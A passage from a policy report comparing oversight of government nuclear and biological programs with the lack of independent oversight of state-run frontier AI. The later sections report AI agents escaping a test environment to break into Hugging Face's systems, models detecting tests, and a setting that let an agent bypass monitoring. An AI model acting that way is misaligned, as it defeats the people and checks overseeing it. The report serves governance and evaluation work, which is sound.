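| The Board (US weapons sites) | President and Senate appoint; no legal limit on dismissal | By law, what it considers necessary; in practice DOE refuses some requests | Nothing | Yes, in an agency of about 110 people | Recommendations and reports to Congress; weekly site reports suspended | President and Senate through empty seats, Congress through the budget |
| Naval Reactors (oversees itself) | President approves the director; two secretaries must agree on removal | Everything | Reactor work that breaks its rules | Yes, many | Yearly reports on doses and releases, by its own staff | Congress |
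| ONR (British warhead factories and dockyards) | Civil ministers | Licensed sites, though it does not assess warhead or reactor designs | Any plant or process on a licensed site | Yes, but they are scarce | Enforcement action | The energy ministry |
| DNSR (British submarine reactors and the Clyde base) | Defence ministry | The work it authorises | The same work, with a final appeal to the defence secretary | Too few; it relies on contractors | No annual reports since 2014–15 | Defence ministry |
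| The French delegate | President appoints; the government may dismiss him at will | All defence nuclear installations and systems | Work he has not authorised, if the minister backs him | Yes, some recruited by the CEA, which runs key sites | Very little about individual sites | Armed forces ministry |
| Select Agent Program (US laboratories) | The two agencies that run it | Registered laboratories, sometimes unannounced | All work with listed agents | Yes, with help from CDC scientists | Totals, without laboratories' names | The same two agencies |
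| Soviet sites | No overseer | – | – | – | – | – |

### Power to stop work

The Board is the only American, British or French overseer in the table that cannot stop anything, but it is hard to find cases in which the others stopped important government work. The clearest is the CDC's suspension of the Army institute at Fort Detrick. Fuel removal at Devonport also ended because the dockyard no longer met the civil regulator's standards. In both cases the regulator answered to a minister who did not need the work. DNSR and the French delegate formally have similar powers, but each answers to the same minister as the program it oversees. There is no public record of either halting anything important, though they publish so little that the lack of a record is weak evidence that they never have.

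In these cases, managers stopped work more often than regulators. The director of Los Alamos paused work at PF-4, the Secretary of the Army suspended work at nine laboratories after Dugway, and AWE closed its own corroded building. An overseer's power to stop work therefore matters mainly when managers disagree with the overseer, or when nobody yet knows how serious a hazard is, as in the tritium dispute.

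Wilson and Rachal (1977), in *Can the government regulate itself?*, gave an early explanation of why one agency can hardly coerce another. A company wants profit, so a regulator can change its behaviour by making violations expensive. A public agency has several goals, some of them vague, and a regulator's demands compete with the rest. The agency also has allies in the legislature, the courts and interest groups, who can often win it an exemption easily. The regulator may even depend on the agency for services. Konisky and Teodoro (2016) report in *When Governments Regulate Governments* that Wilson and Rachal concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible", and that people who want more regulation might do better to leave the work in private hands.

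The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that generates electricity, behaved much as Wilson and Rachal would have predicted. It lost a series of disputes with regulators and in court over its Tellico Dam, then got an exemption from Congress. Britain came close to following their advice with its warhead factories, which it licensed only after contracting out their operation. AWE, the operator, kept its licences when the ministry took full ownership of it in 2021, so it may be enough for the operator to be a company, even if the government owns it.

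### Public and private plants under the same law

Until 2016, nearly all the research on governments regulating governments consisted of case studies. Konisky and Teodoro compared thousands of public and private facilities under two American environmental laws. For the Clean Air Act, they used records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants, 11 percent of them government-owned, and 1,009 hospitals, 18 percent of them government-owned. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people. Of these utilities, 89 percent were public.

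The study compares these facilities because a public hospital does much the same work as a private one. Its statistical models also account for size, earlier violations, local incomes, state and year, among other things. The table gives the percentages for violations relative to the average facility.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
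| Any violation of air rules | 9 percent more likely | Yes |
| Serious, often persistent, air violation | 20 percent more likely | Yes |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14 percent more | Yes |
| Testing and reporting violations at water utilities | 29 percent more | Yes |
| Fine after an air violation | 20 percent less likely | Yes |
| Any punitive measure after an air violation | 1 percent less likely | No |
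| Formal action after a water violation | 3 percent less likely | No |

The differences are modest. About 11 percent of the plants and hospitals broke air rules in a given year, and public ownership added roughly one percentage point. The evidence that regulators go easier on governments is weaker, since of the differences in enforcement, only the one in fines was statistically significant. When Konisky and Teodoro added every other kind of large air polluter to the comparison, the difference in violations was no longer significant, probably because the facilities had too little in common.

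Town waterworks are also very different from plutonium plants, and federal agencies owned only 15 of the power plants, 49 of the hospitals and 73 of the water utilities. Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). The compliance gap between government and private facilities could be wider for weapons work. Davies and Probst (2001), in *Regulating Government*, called DOE's nuclear sites the worst hazardous waste problem in the country, though they found the government's pollution data "woefully inadequate".

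The cases support part of Wilson and Rachal's argument. Fines hardly work between parts of the same government, and the British and American authorities have largely given up on them. But the CDC did coerce the Army, because it controlled a permit and did not need the institute's output. A similar threat is much less credible against a plant like Pantex, which the country cannot replace.

### Access by law and by goodwill

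The Board has an unusually strong legal right to information, but its access has lately been poor. DOE refused no requests in 2021 under the same law, so the law's wording does not explain the decline. After 2021, DOE became less willing to cooperate and the Board lost all but one of its members.

A program can voluntarily give an overseer more than the law requires, as with the NRC's reviews of naval reactor designs, but only for as long as the program remains willing.

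ONR and the Select Agent Program have more dependable access, because it is a condition of the permit. A laboratory that turned inspectors away would risk its registration. But when DOE withholds a document from the Board, the main consequence is a mention in a report to Congress, and the plant keeps operating. The Board's subpoena power may be little help, because a court would have to act against another part of the executive branch, and a lone member may not have the authority to begin that process.

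The overseers with the fullest access also tend to publish the least. Naval Reactors, DNSR and the French delegate work inside the same classified system as the people they check and apparently rarely have to fight for documents, but the public learns little from them. The Board has published far more but has had to argue about what it may see. A government can give an outside body both access and the right to publish, but it must then trust that body to remove secrets before publishing.

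### Who notices a fault first

Operators often notice a fault before inspectors do. At PF-4 in the first half of 2013, laboratory staff found most of the criticality violations, and the Board's staff found only one. Operators were also the first to notice the faults at Vulcan and in AWE's corroded building. They are on site every day, and a fault they fix quietly may never become public, so the published cases probably understate the share of faults they find first.

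Inspectors were best at finding visible faults, such as a propped-open door at Fort Detrick or a container in the wrong part of a glovebox. Outsiders noticed problems with material that left the site, such as Dugway's live anthrax and the CDC's contaminated bird flu sample. The cheating at Charleston came to light only when a sailor reported it. Several other problems, including the smallpox vials, were found by chance.

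Inspectors visited both Dugway and the Los Alamos waste site, but at each they failed to notice that a procedure itself was wrong. Testing samples elsewhere can catch such mistakes without revealing many secrets to the tester, but measurements taken outside a site usually come too late to prevent a release.

### Secrecy, loyalty and learning

The cheating at Charleston went on for years before anyone reported it. *The Limits of Safety* (Sagan, 1993) offers an explanation for that kind of silence. For the book, political scientist Scott Sagan searched American national security archives for accidents and near-accidents with nuclear weapons, and used them to test two theories about hazardous organisations.

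In his normal accident theory, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are so complex, and their parts so tightly linked, that serious accidents are inevitable. The Navy's account of the *Thresher*, in which a safety shutdown helped sink the submarine, fits this theory well.

Todd La Porte and colleagues at Berkeley developed high reliability theory by studying air traffic control, a Californian electricity company and flight operations on two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. These organisations had far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory seemed to predict. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Sagan's fair summary of the idea, that a well-designed organisation can "compensate for well-known human frailties". Its leaders put safety first, build in backups, let people close to a problem act on it, train constantly and learn from near misses.

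Sagan found that the nuclear commands had many of these features and still had dangerous incidents. Backup devices sometimes shared a hidden weakness, so a single cause could disable several at once. The commands also learned too little from their mistakes. *Limits of safety*, a conference paper on the same research, attributes this to the "parochial interests" of their members. The Berkeley group regarded a strong shared culture as a safeguard, but Sagan argued that loyalty to a unit can lead people to hide mistakes to protect its reputation. Secrecy makes this easier because few outsiders can compare the official story with the records.

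*The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* (Bourrier, 2011) describes several replies from the high-reliability theorists. La Porte denied that the theories competed and presented his group's work as a continuation of Perrow's, though Perrow disagreed. The group had chosen organisations that did well, to see how they managed it, and did not mean "high reliability" as an absolute standard. One member, Gene Rochlin, would have preferred "reliability-seeking". The researchers also watched people at work, while Sagan and Perrow relied on documents, many written after something had gone wrong. Perrow answered that the researchers had grown too close to the people they were studying.

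Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) think the two camps talked past each other, partly because they did not distinguish reliability from safety. The treatment used at Dugway shows the difference, since a laboratory could reliably give every batch the same inadequate dose.

Secrecy is a problem under either theory. According to Bourrier, the Berkeley group originally reserved its label for organisations that society insisted must not fail. The public cannot insist on this for work it knows nothing about, so a secret program needs someone else to insist on it. Sagan's account does not hold for every military organisation, though. Naval Reactors is loyal and secretive, yet its training reactors still produced thousands of reports of trivial faults.

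### Weakening an overseer without abolishing it

A government does not have to abolish an overseer to weaken it. The cases show several quieter ways:

- leaving seats empty, as with the Board
- narrowing its remit by definition, as DOE did in 2018 when it left workers out of "the public"
- postponing an answer, as NNSA did over the Pantex testers
- ending its public reports, as the British ministry did with DNSR's
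- moving its technical advisers closer to the program, as France did in 2025
- giving it a competing duty, as Britain is doing with ONR and economic growth

Most of these steps need no new law, and a seat can stay empty without anyone deciding to leave it empty, so intent is hard to prove. A slow Senate or a shortage of engineers can do as much damage as a hostile minister. The Board's members also caused some of the damage themselves by quarrelling.

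The last column of the table suggests that an overseer independent of one body usually depends on another. DNSR and the French delegate cannot lose a quorum, but the ministry that runs the program also controls their resources. The Board is independent of DOE, but it needs the president and the Senate to fill its seats. Legislatures can undo some of the damage to oversight, but slowly. Congress took 19 months to respond to DOE's 2018 order, and the act it passed also made it harder for the Board to keep its members.

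### Limits of the evidence

Seven arrangements in four countries are too few to isolate the effect of oversight, because the countries and the work differ in so many other ways. Serious accidents are also too rare for accident counts to show the effect reliably. If a site with no overseer has one every 50 years on average, and a good overseer halves the rate, ten sites without an overseer would have about six accidents in 30 years and ten overseen sites about three. Even with an effect that large, the overseen sites would have about a one in five chance of having at least as many accidents as the others.

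The records are also biased. Programs keep most of the records, and overseers that publish more tend to look worse. The Board's troubles are publicly documented at length, while the French delegate may have had similar troubles that outsiders never heard about.

Governments also tend to create overseers after something has gone wrong. The American weapons plants were in such poor condition in 1988 that they would probably have become safer without the Board, if only because production was about to end. Comparing a site before and after its overseer arrived therefore overstates the overseer's effect. Comparing sites with and without overseers could understate it, because governments may send overseers to the most dangerous places.

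These problems rule out any claim about how many accidents an overseer prevents. The cases cannot show whether licensing is safer than advice, or whether an outside inspector would improve Naval Reactors. They provide better evidence about what an overseer can do, because a single well-documented case can show that something is possible. They show that a department can refuse formal safety advice and keep a plant running, that a civilian agency can close a military laboratory, that a department can withhold information despite a strong law, and that regular inspections can miss a serious fault for years. Konisky and Teodoro's finding about public ownership holds for ordinary American power plants, hospitals and waterworks. Extending it to secret plants is a plausible guess, since secrecy removes some of the pressure to comply.

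## Who oversees governments' own frontier AI now

No country appears to have an independent safety regulator for the frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) that its own government trains or runs. In the United States, the departments that use the models also write most of the rules for them and check their own compliance. Congress and its auditors can ask questions, but AI has no equivalent of the Board, which has its own engineers and a legal right to enter the weapons plants.

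### What governments run

Companies supply most of the frontier AI that governments use. In May 2026 the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to put AI on its classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. The department has since added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its general AI platform. The department counted 378 uses of AI as of February, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit dated October 14, 2026. Many of these do not involve frontier models. Maven, for example, dates from 2017 and picks out objects in images and video.

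DOE both builds and tests AI. It runs OpenAI models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, leads a national program to apply AI to science and security, and checks companies' models for nuclear risks.

Some governments have trained general-purpose models openly. Swiss public universities released one called Apertus in 2025, and an Abu Dhabi government research institute makes the Falcon models. Both were behind the best commercial models when they were released. No government is publicly known to have trained a frontier model in secret.

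That is only weak evidence that none has. Training such a model from scratch takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a small city. This would be hard to hide in a new building but easier in a data centre a company already runs. Taking a company's finished model and training it further in secret would be easier still, because it needs far less computing power. This further training can give the model new skills or stop it refusing dangerous requests.

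In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The United States has not announced one. But the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) allows agencies to customise AI or develop it themselves where a commercial product would not suit their security or mission needs. It also orders a plan for new high-security computing centres, which a state-run frontier program would need in addition to that permission.

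### The American rules since June 2026

President Biden issued the previous memorandum, NSM-25, in October 2024. Its accompanying framework banned some uses of AI, such as taking humans out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. For other "high-impact" uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system, and list the use in a yearly inventory. An agency's chief AI officer could waive some of these requirements, so the framework was also self-regulation. But it produced documents that an inspector general or a congressional committee could request.

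President Trump's memorandum, NSPM-11, rescinded NSM-25 and its accompanying guidance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the old memorandum outdated and says it burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". EPIC, an American privacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new one tells agencies to respect civil liberties but gives them little idea how. The ban on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI partly survives in the defense act for fiscal 2025, in which Congress declared that AI should not weaken human control over nuclear weapons.

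NSPM-11 requires AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines "controllable" as the ability to monitor a system and correct it. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to propose common testing methods and a strategy for managing AI risks. But the agencies that use the AI do nearly all of this work, and White House advisers and officials review it. The main policy on governing AI in national security systems comes from the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, whose members largely represent the departments that run those systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) sets out the committee's structure and the role of the director of the National Security Agency, who is the "National Manager" for these systems and also heads an agency that uses them.

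The memorandum's section on accountability makes commanders and agency heads answerable only for obligations about free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and privacy. The requirement that AI be reliable and controllable is in a different section, which does not say who is answerable for a failure. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may specify this, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

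NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that no company can switch off an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic early in 2026 because the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. An army can reasonably object to a supplier being able to disable its equipment in a war. But the rule also makes it harder to keep these systems safe, because a developer that discovered a dangerous flaw after delivery would need the government's permission to fix it.

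#### Autonomous weapons

The most detailed public rule is the Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09* (2023), on autonomy in weapon systems. It requires designs that let people exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. Senior officials, all of whom work for the department, must review certain autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the military fields them, although the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

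The directive covers only a small part of what frontier models do. It excludes cyber capabilities, and according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, it sets no specific testing rules for AI. A model that breaks into computer networks or summarises intelligence could fall entirely outside it.

NSPM-11 gave the department 90 days to update the directive. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on June 12 to ask whether anyone had analysed how rushing the revision might endanger American troops. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) adds that the department has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the existing directive. The deadline fell in early September, and the department does not appear to have published a revised version.

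#### The defense acts

Congress has mostly imposed reporting requirements. Since fiscal 2024 the department has had to notify Congress when it changes the directive, and the fiscal 2025 act requires yearly reports on the autonomous weapons the department approves and deploys. AGORA, a database of AI laws and bills, lists another provision that requires the department to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any waiver and give the reasons and expected duration.

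The fiscal 2026 defense act went further on frontier AI by telling the department to create two internal groups. One is a team to write a common method for assessing AI models. The other is a steering committee of senior officials to study much more capable systems, including how people could override them. Neither provision requires the department to get outside approval before it uses a model. Congress usually passes the defense act in December, so the fiscal 2027 act could still add to these rules.

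### The Pentagon's checks on itself

GAO's October audit is the best public evidence of how the internal checks work. It covers "Responsible AI", the department's name for its approach to safe and trustworthy AI. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer has the main responsibility both for developing and deploying AI across the department and for overseeing whether the department does so responsibly. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar dual role.

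Few people work on the oversight half of the job. The officer's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials did not expect to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's Responsible AI plan were unfinished in April. A council meant to help parts of the department solve problems together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Staff said they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI.

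GAO also surveyed officials responsible for ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main results:

- Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field.
- Four said that the project's requirements did not align with the department's six principles for responsible AI.
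- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, as the principles encourage.

Ten projects out of more than 300 cannot show how common these problems are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Most of the officials had taken at least first steps to apply the principles. The principles come from a 2021 memorandum rather than a binding instruction, so they are weaker than rules.

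The department agreed to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage, but had done neither by October 22. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier AI recommendations that it had not yet implemented.

Some of the internal rules are more concrete. A software instruction in force since September 8 treats code written by AI as unverified and requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security. Teams must also record which models they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. If an inspector were assigned, they could check compliance fairly easily.

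### Inspectors general, committees and the privacy board

Several bodies outside the chain of command can look at national security AI. Congress created none of them for that purpose.

| Body | What it may see | AI expertise | Recent state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general of the Pentagon and intelligence agencies | Nearly all agency records, but the agency's head can block an inquiry on national security grounds and must tell Congress | Some auditors; most of the work concerns money, contracts and misconduct | President Trump dismissed about 17 across the government in January 2025, including the Pentagon's |
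| Armed services committees | Reports that the law requires, classified briefings and whatever else they can obtain | Small staffs that cover many subjects | Working |
| Intelligence committees | By law, enough to keep them "fully and currently informed"; for some covert action, only eight leaders of Congress | Small staffs that cover many subjects | Working |
| GAO | Defense Department records; access to intelligence agencies is harder | Its own technologists and a published method for auditing AI | Working |
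| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Classified records on counterterrorism programs | Included a computer scientist until January 2025 | Without a quorum for most of 2025 |

Inspectors general come closest to an internal regulator because they have investigators inside the department and report to Congress as well as to its head. But they usually examine a program after it has started, and they recommend changes rather than order them. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the president had broken the law by dismissing inspectors general, but she did not reinstate them, so their successors know they could be dismissed the same way.

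The privacy board's decline resembles that of the nuclear safety board. It has five seats, and in January 2025 the White House removed its three Democratic members, leaving one. A judge later ruled against the removals, but an appeals court let them stand. One of the three, Edward Felten, was a computer science professor at Princeton, so the board lost technical knowledge as well as its quorum. Even at full strength, the board had only narrow oversight of AI, because its job is to protect privacy and civil liberties in efforts against terrorism. That could include AI that searches intercepted messages, but not a laboratory where a new model might escape its controls.

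The congressional committees have much more power, since Congress can withhold money or change the law. But they struggle to get timely information about programs they may not know exist. A Senate committee asked for GAO's audit in 2024, but GAO didn't publish it until October 2026, after companies had replaced their leading models several times. Individual members depend on the majority to call hearings or issue subpoenas. After NSPM-11 came out, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat in a Republican Senate, could only demand hearings, as The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports.

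The committees also depend on what the department writes for them. Congress required 500 reports from the Pentagon in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, says AI can now draft in five hours a report that used to take 200 hours of staff time (Fortune, 2026). An official who spends 200 hours assembling a report may notice problems that someone checking an AI draft would miss, though some of those reports probably don't warrant more than five hours.

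### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. Monitor models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities, and prevent them from hacking into other systems.
2. Give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work.
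3. Have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess them.
4. Have an independent committee of the company's board oversee the whole arrangement.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026) and described it as self-policing (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). It does not create a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

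The government signed the accord but took on none of its duties. The text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, applies to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", so a defense laboratory that trained one would not need an outside auditor. The accord might cover government work indirectly if a company's auditor also examined the version the company supplies for classified networks. That auditor would need a clearance and, under the need-to-know rule, the agency's consent, neither of which the accord addresses.

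An earlier order, which the president issued in June, has a similar limit. It set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine companies' frontier models before public release, so it doesn't cover models that an agency builds for secret use and never releases.

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials with 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Its charter reportedly covers threats to banks, power, transport and water, and whether AI companies should have to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the White House has not published details about the group. Officials quoted in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* expect industry to remain the main manager of risk.

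The Force can recommend new rules, but its recommendations do not bind companies or the government. It could recommend outside oversight of the government's own AI, but its membership makes that unlikely. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence, and Hegseth is a member. Emil Michael is one of three vice-chairmen, and the Pentagon's AI officer is now in his part of the department. Michael therefore oversees both much of the Pentagon's AI development and the office that checks it, and he will help write the advice to the president on AI risk. The Force's report goes to Trump and his chief of staff.

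Democrats in the House have criticised the Force for lacking authority from Congress. This matters more than it would for a study group, because the Force's charter reportedly allows the administration to extend its work or hand its functions to an agency.

### The European Union and Britain

The EU's AI Act is the most extensive AI law in force in the West, but Article 2 excludes AI systems that public or private organisations supply or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". EU countries insisted on the exclusion, and the EU's founding treaties give them sole responsibility for national security.

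The EU's AI Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes. If an army's system also helps the police, the Act applies to the police use. A company that sells a general-purpose model to the public must still meet its duties under the Act if a defence ministry is also a customer. But a model that a ministry trained only for its own military use would be outside the Act, and the EU's AI Office would have no right to see it. Each country could regulate such a model itself, as France does with its secret nuclear installations.

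Britain has no general AI law. Its AI Security Institute, part of the technology ministry, tests companies' frontier models with their cooperation, but it is not a regulator and does not license what the Ministry of Defence uses. The Ministry of Defence has its own directive on "dependable" AI, JSP 936, and each main part of defence has a senior officer responsible for applying it. An advisory panel includes people from universities, industry and civil society, but it cannot approve or forbid projects. The panel had met ten times when the officers published their first report, the UK Government's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

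A senior judge, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, oversees surveillance by the British intelligence agencies and has a panel of technical advisers. The commissioner's staff could examine an AI tool that sorts intercepted messages, but they are not responsible for general model safety. The defence side lacks even an internal regulator for AI like the one it has for nuclear safety (DNSR).

### Whether command and legal review are enough

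American officials argue that the armed forces already have what they need to use AI safely. NSPM-11 bases public trust in the military on an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from elections down to the people who carry out a mission. Commanders answer for the weapons under their command, and military lawyers review new weapons before the services acquire them. The laws of war and the Constitution apply whether or not a computer took part in a decision. On this view, a new regulator would duplicate these checks and allow someone who is not responsible for winning a war to slow it down.

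Officials also think delay is dangerous. In a January 2026 speech, Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how reliably a model does what people intend). Clayton has made a similar point about the consequences of not being first.

Legal review is a real check, and unlike review by many outside overseers, it happens before a weapon enters service. But lawyers can assess only the evidence that engineers give them, and both work for the same department. Command responsibility works best when a commander can understand and control what a subordinate or machine is doing, and it tends to operate after something has gone wrong. The AEC's chain of command did not stop it from approving the Lake Erie reactor despite its experts' doubts.

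In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House lawyer, makes the broader case against relying on existing checks. The first black box is the national security system, whose decisions the public cannot see. The second is AI, because even a model's developers often cannot explain how it reached a particular answer. Deeks argues that using AI within the national security system makes it much harder to tell whether officials are acting lawfully and competently, and whether they can justify what they do.

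Secrecy and opacity compound each other because each blocks the usual remedy for the other. A cleared inspector can normally ask the people in charge of a secret program to explain their decisions, but those people may not know the answer if an opaque model is involved. Outside researchers can test an opaque public model thousands of times, compare results and publish its failures. Secrecy prevents most of them from doing that with a classified model. In the *Reynolds* case, a judge could have learned from the Air Force's accident report that an engine caught fire, but might not be able to learn from a classified targeting model's records why it chose a building.

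People are opaque too, and inspectors could measure a model's error rate without understanding its inner workings if they had the model, realistic test cases and enough computing power. Similarly, Dugway could have tested whether its anthrax was dead without knowing how radiation kills each spore. But a model that does well in tests may still behave badly in a war, and none of the American bodies in the table routinely runs such tests on classified models. Deeks's argument also has less force for simple tools, such as software that counts vehicles in a photograph, because a person can check the answer.

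On October 5 the Pentagon's deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered a pilot of AI tools to help classify and declassify documents, with a first version due within 180 days. If the pilot works, the tools will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions. Feinberg has good reason to try this, since officials using outdated methods make many errors and often overclassify, and the department has a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. Better tools could let overseers and the public see more. But if the tools wrongly mark a safety report as secret, the officials who rely on them may find it hard to explain why.

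## Could these arrangements cover state-run frontier AI?

Suppose a government trains a frontier model on a classified cluster, a guarded data centre with tens of thousands of chips, and plans to use the model across its agencies. One ministry runs the program. Training takes 120 days. From day 60, the program's engineers use unfinished versions to write code and run experiments. On day 150, the tax office, the intelligence service and the armed forces each receive a copy. This invented schedule gives each kind of overseer specific events to oversee.

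Much of the danger in this example comes before day 150. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their sealed-off test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for companies, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that checks on a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A secret government model would also miss most of the usual outside tests, which happen because a company is about to release a model to the public.

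### Four overseers for one model

| Design | Who would need clearance | What they would examine | When they could intervene | How the program could get round them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory board | Five members and perhaps 100 staff, some resident at the cluster | Training records, test results, monitoring logs, incident reports | At any time, but only with advice | Reject the advice in secret, or say that inspectors do not need to know |
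| Self-regulating office on the naval pattern | Nobody new, since its engineers already work on the model | Everything | At any time, with orders that bind every agency using the model | It would not have to, if the director wanted to hurry |
| Licensing regulator | Inspectors and the officials who decide on licences | The safety case for each stage | Before training, before engineers use the model, before each agency gets a copy | Call a new model an update of a licensed one, or obtain an exemption |
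| Sister agency | A team whose members mostly hold clearances already | The cluster, and how each agency uses its copy | During inspections, or by suspending a permit if the law provides for one | Give the inspectors' own agency a copy it comes to depend on |

An advisory board for state-run AI would lose its main source of influence, publicity, if the program were classified. The Board can embarrass DOE because the Secretary has to answer each recommendation in public, but the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) lifts that requirement for classified information. If the model's existence were secret, only a few congressional committees would read the ministry's refusal to follow a recommendation. The AI board would need a substitute, perhaps a rule that the minister must defend each refusal before the legislature in closed session within days.

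Several of Rickover's methods at Naval Reactors would transfer well. The office could post a representative in each agency that used the model, who would answer to the office's director rather than the agency's head. It could also require a report whenever the model misbehaved in a small way, such as opening a file it did not need. Rickover's conservatism would not transfer well, because a frontier program builds something nobody has run before.

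A licensing regulator would have the clearest power in the example, because it could refuse to let engineers use an unfinished version on day 60. British experience suggests putting the cluster in a company, even one the ministry owns, so that the regulator can license and prosecute it as ONR can with AWE. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a new model, because developers adjust their models continually. Requiring a licence for every change would overwhelm the regulator with applications, but if small changes were exempt, the program could split a large change into small ones.

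The CDC was able to close the Army's institute at Fort Detrick partly because it did not need the institute's work. In the example, every agency uses the model, so the inspecting agency would too. The legislature could choose one agency as inspector and forbid it to use the model. In Britain, the AI Security Institute would be a natural candidate, since it already tests companies' models and is outside the defence ministry. Its inspectors would know less about how the model behaved in daily work, but that seems tolerable.

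### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Nuclear overseers and operators at least agree on the physics, though the Board and Los Alamos still reached different answers about PF-4. Plutonium also burns the same way whether or not an inspector is present, while some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at the policy organisation GovAI, gives several examples. During one stage of training, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model remarked in its written reasoning that it might be undergoing a test rose from 2 percent to over 20 percent. Anthropic's automated checks found no severe misalignment in one experimental model, even though the model was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Bad behaviour can also be visible partway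 through training and then leave no trace in the finished model. An inspector in the example should therefore trust a clean test result less than a clean radiation survey, and should also ask for the training records.

Nuclear-style inspection suits the cluster itself well, because it is a large, fixed building where inspectors can count the chips and read the electricity meter. But training produces a set of files that the agencies can copy, retrain and connect to new tools. If a regulator closed PF-4, work with plutonium there would stop, whereas closing the cluster on day 160 would leave the three agencies' copies running.

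The overseer would therefore need authority over every agency that held the model, and a register of copies like the one the Select Agent Program keeps for laboratories. Software is easier to check than anthrax in one way, because an inspector can compute a short digital fingerprint of a copy and confirm that it matches the approved version. But the fingerprint doesn't help with unregistered copies or cover the software around the model, where a small change can matter a great deal. At Anthropic, an outside tester found that changing a single setting would let an AI agent's activity bypass the monitoring system entirely.

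AI also has no agreed counterpart of the 25 rem benchmark that DOE uses in judging a safety basis. A safety case doesn't need one, because it can rest on several kinds of evidence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a related method, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims.

At OpenAI, Apollo is to test four claims about "subversion", which means a model covertly working against its developers:

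- training did not give the model an incentive to do it
- strong tests and deliberate attacks do not provoke it
- models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it

Testing could refute most of these claims with a single counterexample, but it can't fully confirm them. That makes them easy to accept on thin evidence if everyone already expects the model to be safe, as people did with the Nimrod. The government in the example could reduce this risk by borrowing the most practical part of a safety basis, the list of required controls. If the safety case specified which networks the model could reach, which tools it could use and who could retrain it, inspectors could check those limits on any ordinary day.

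### Can advice keep up?

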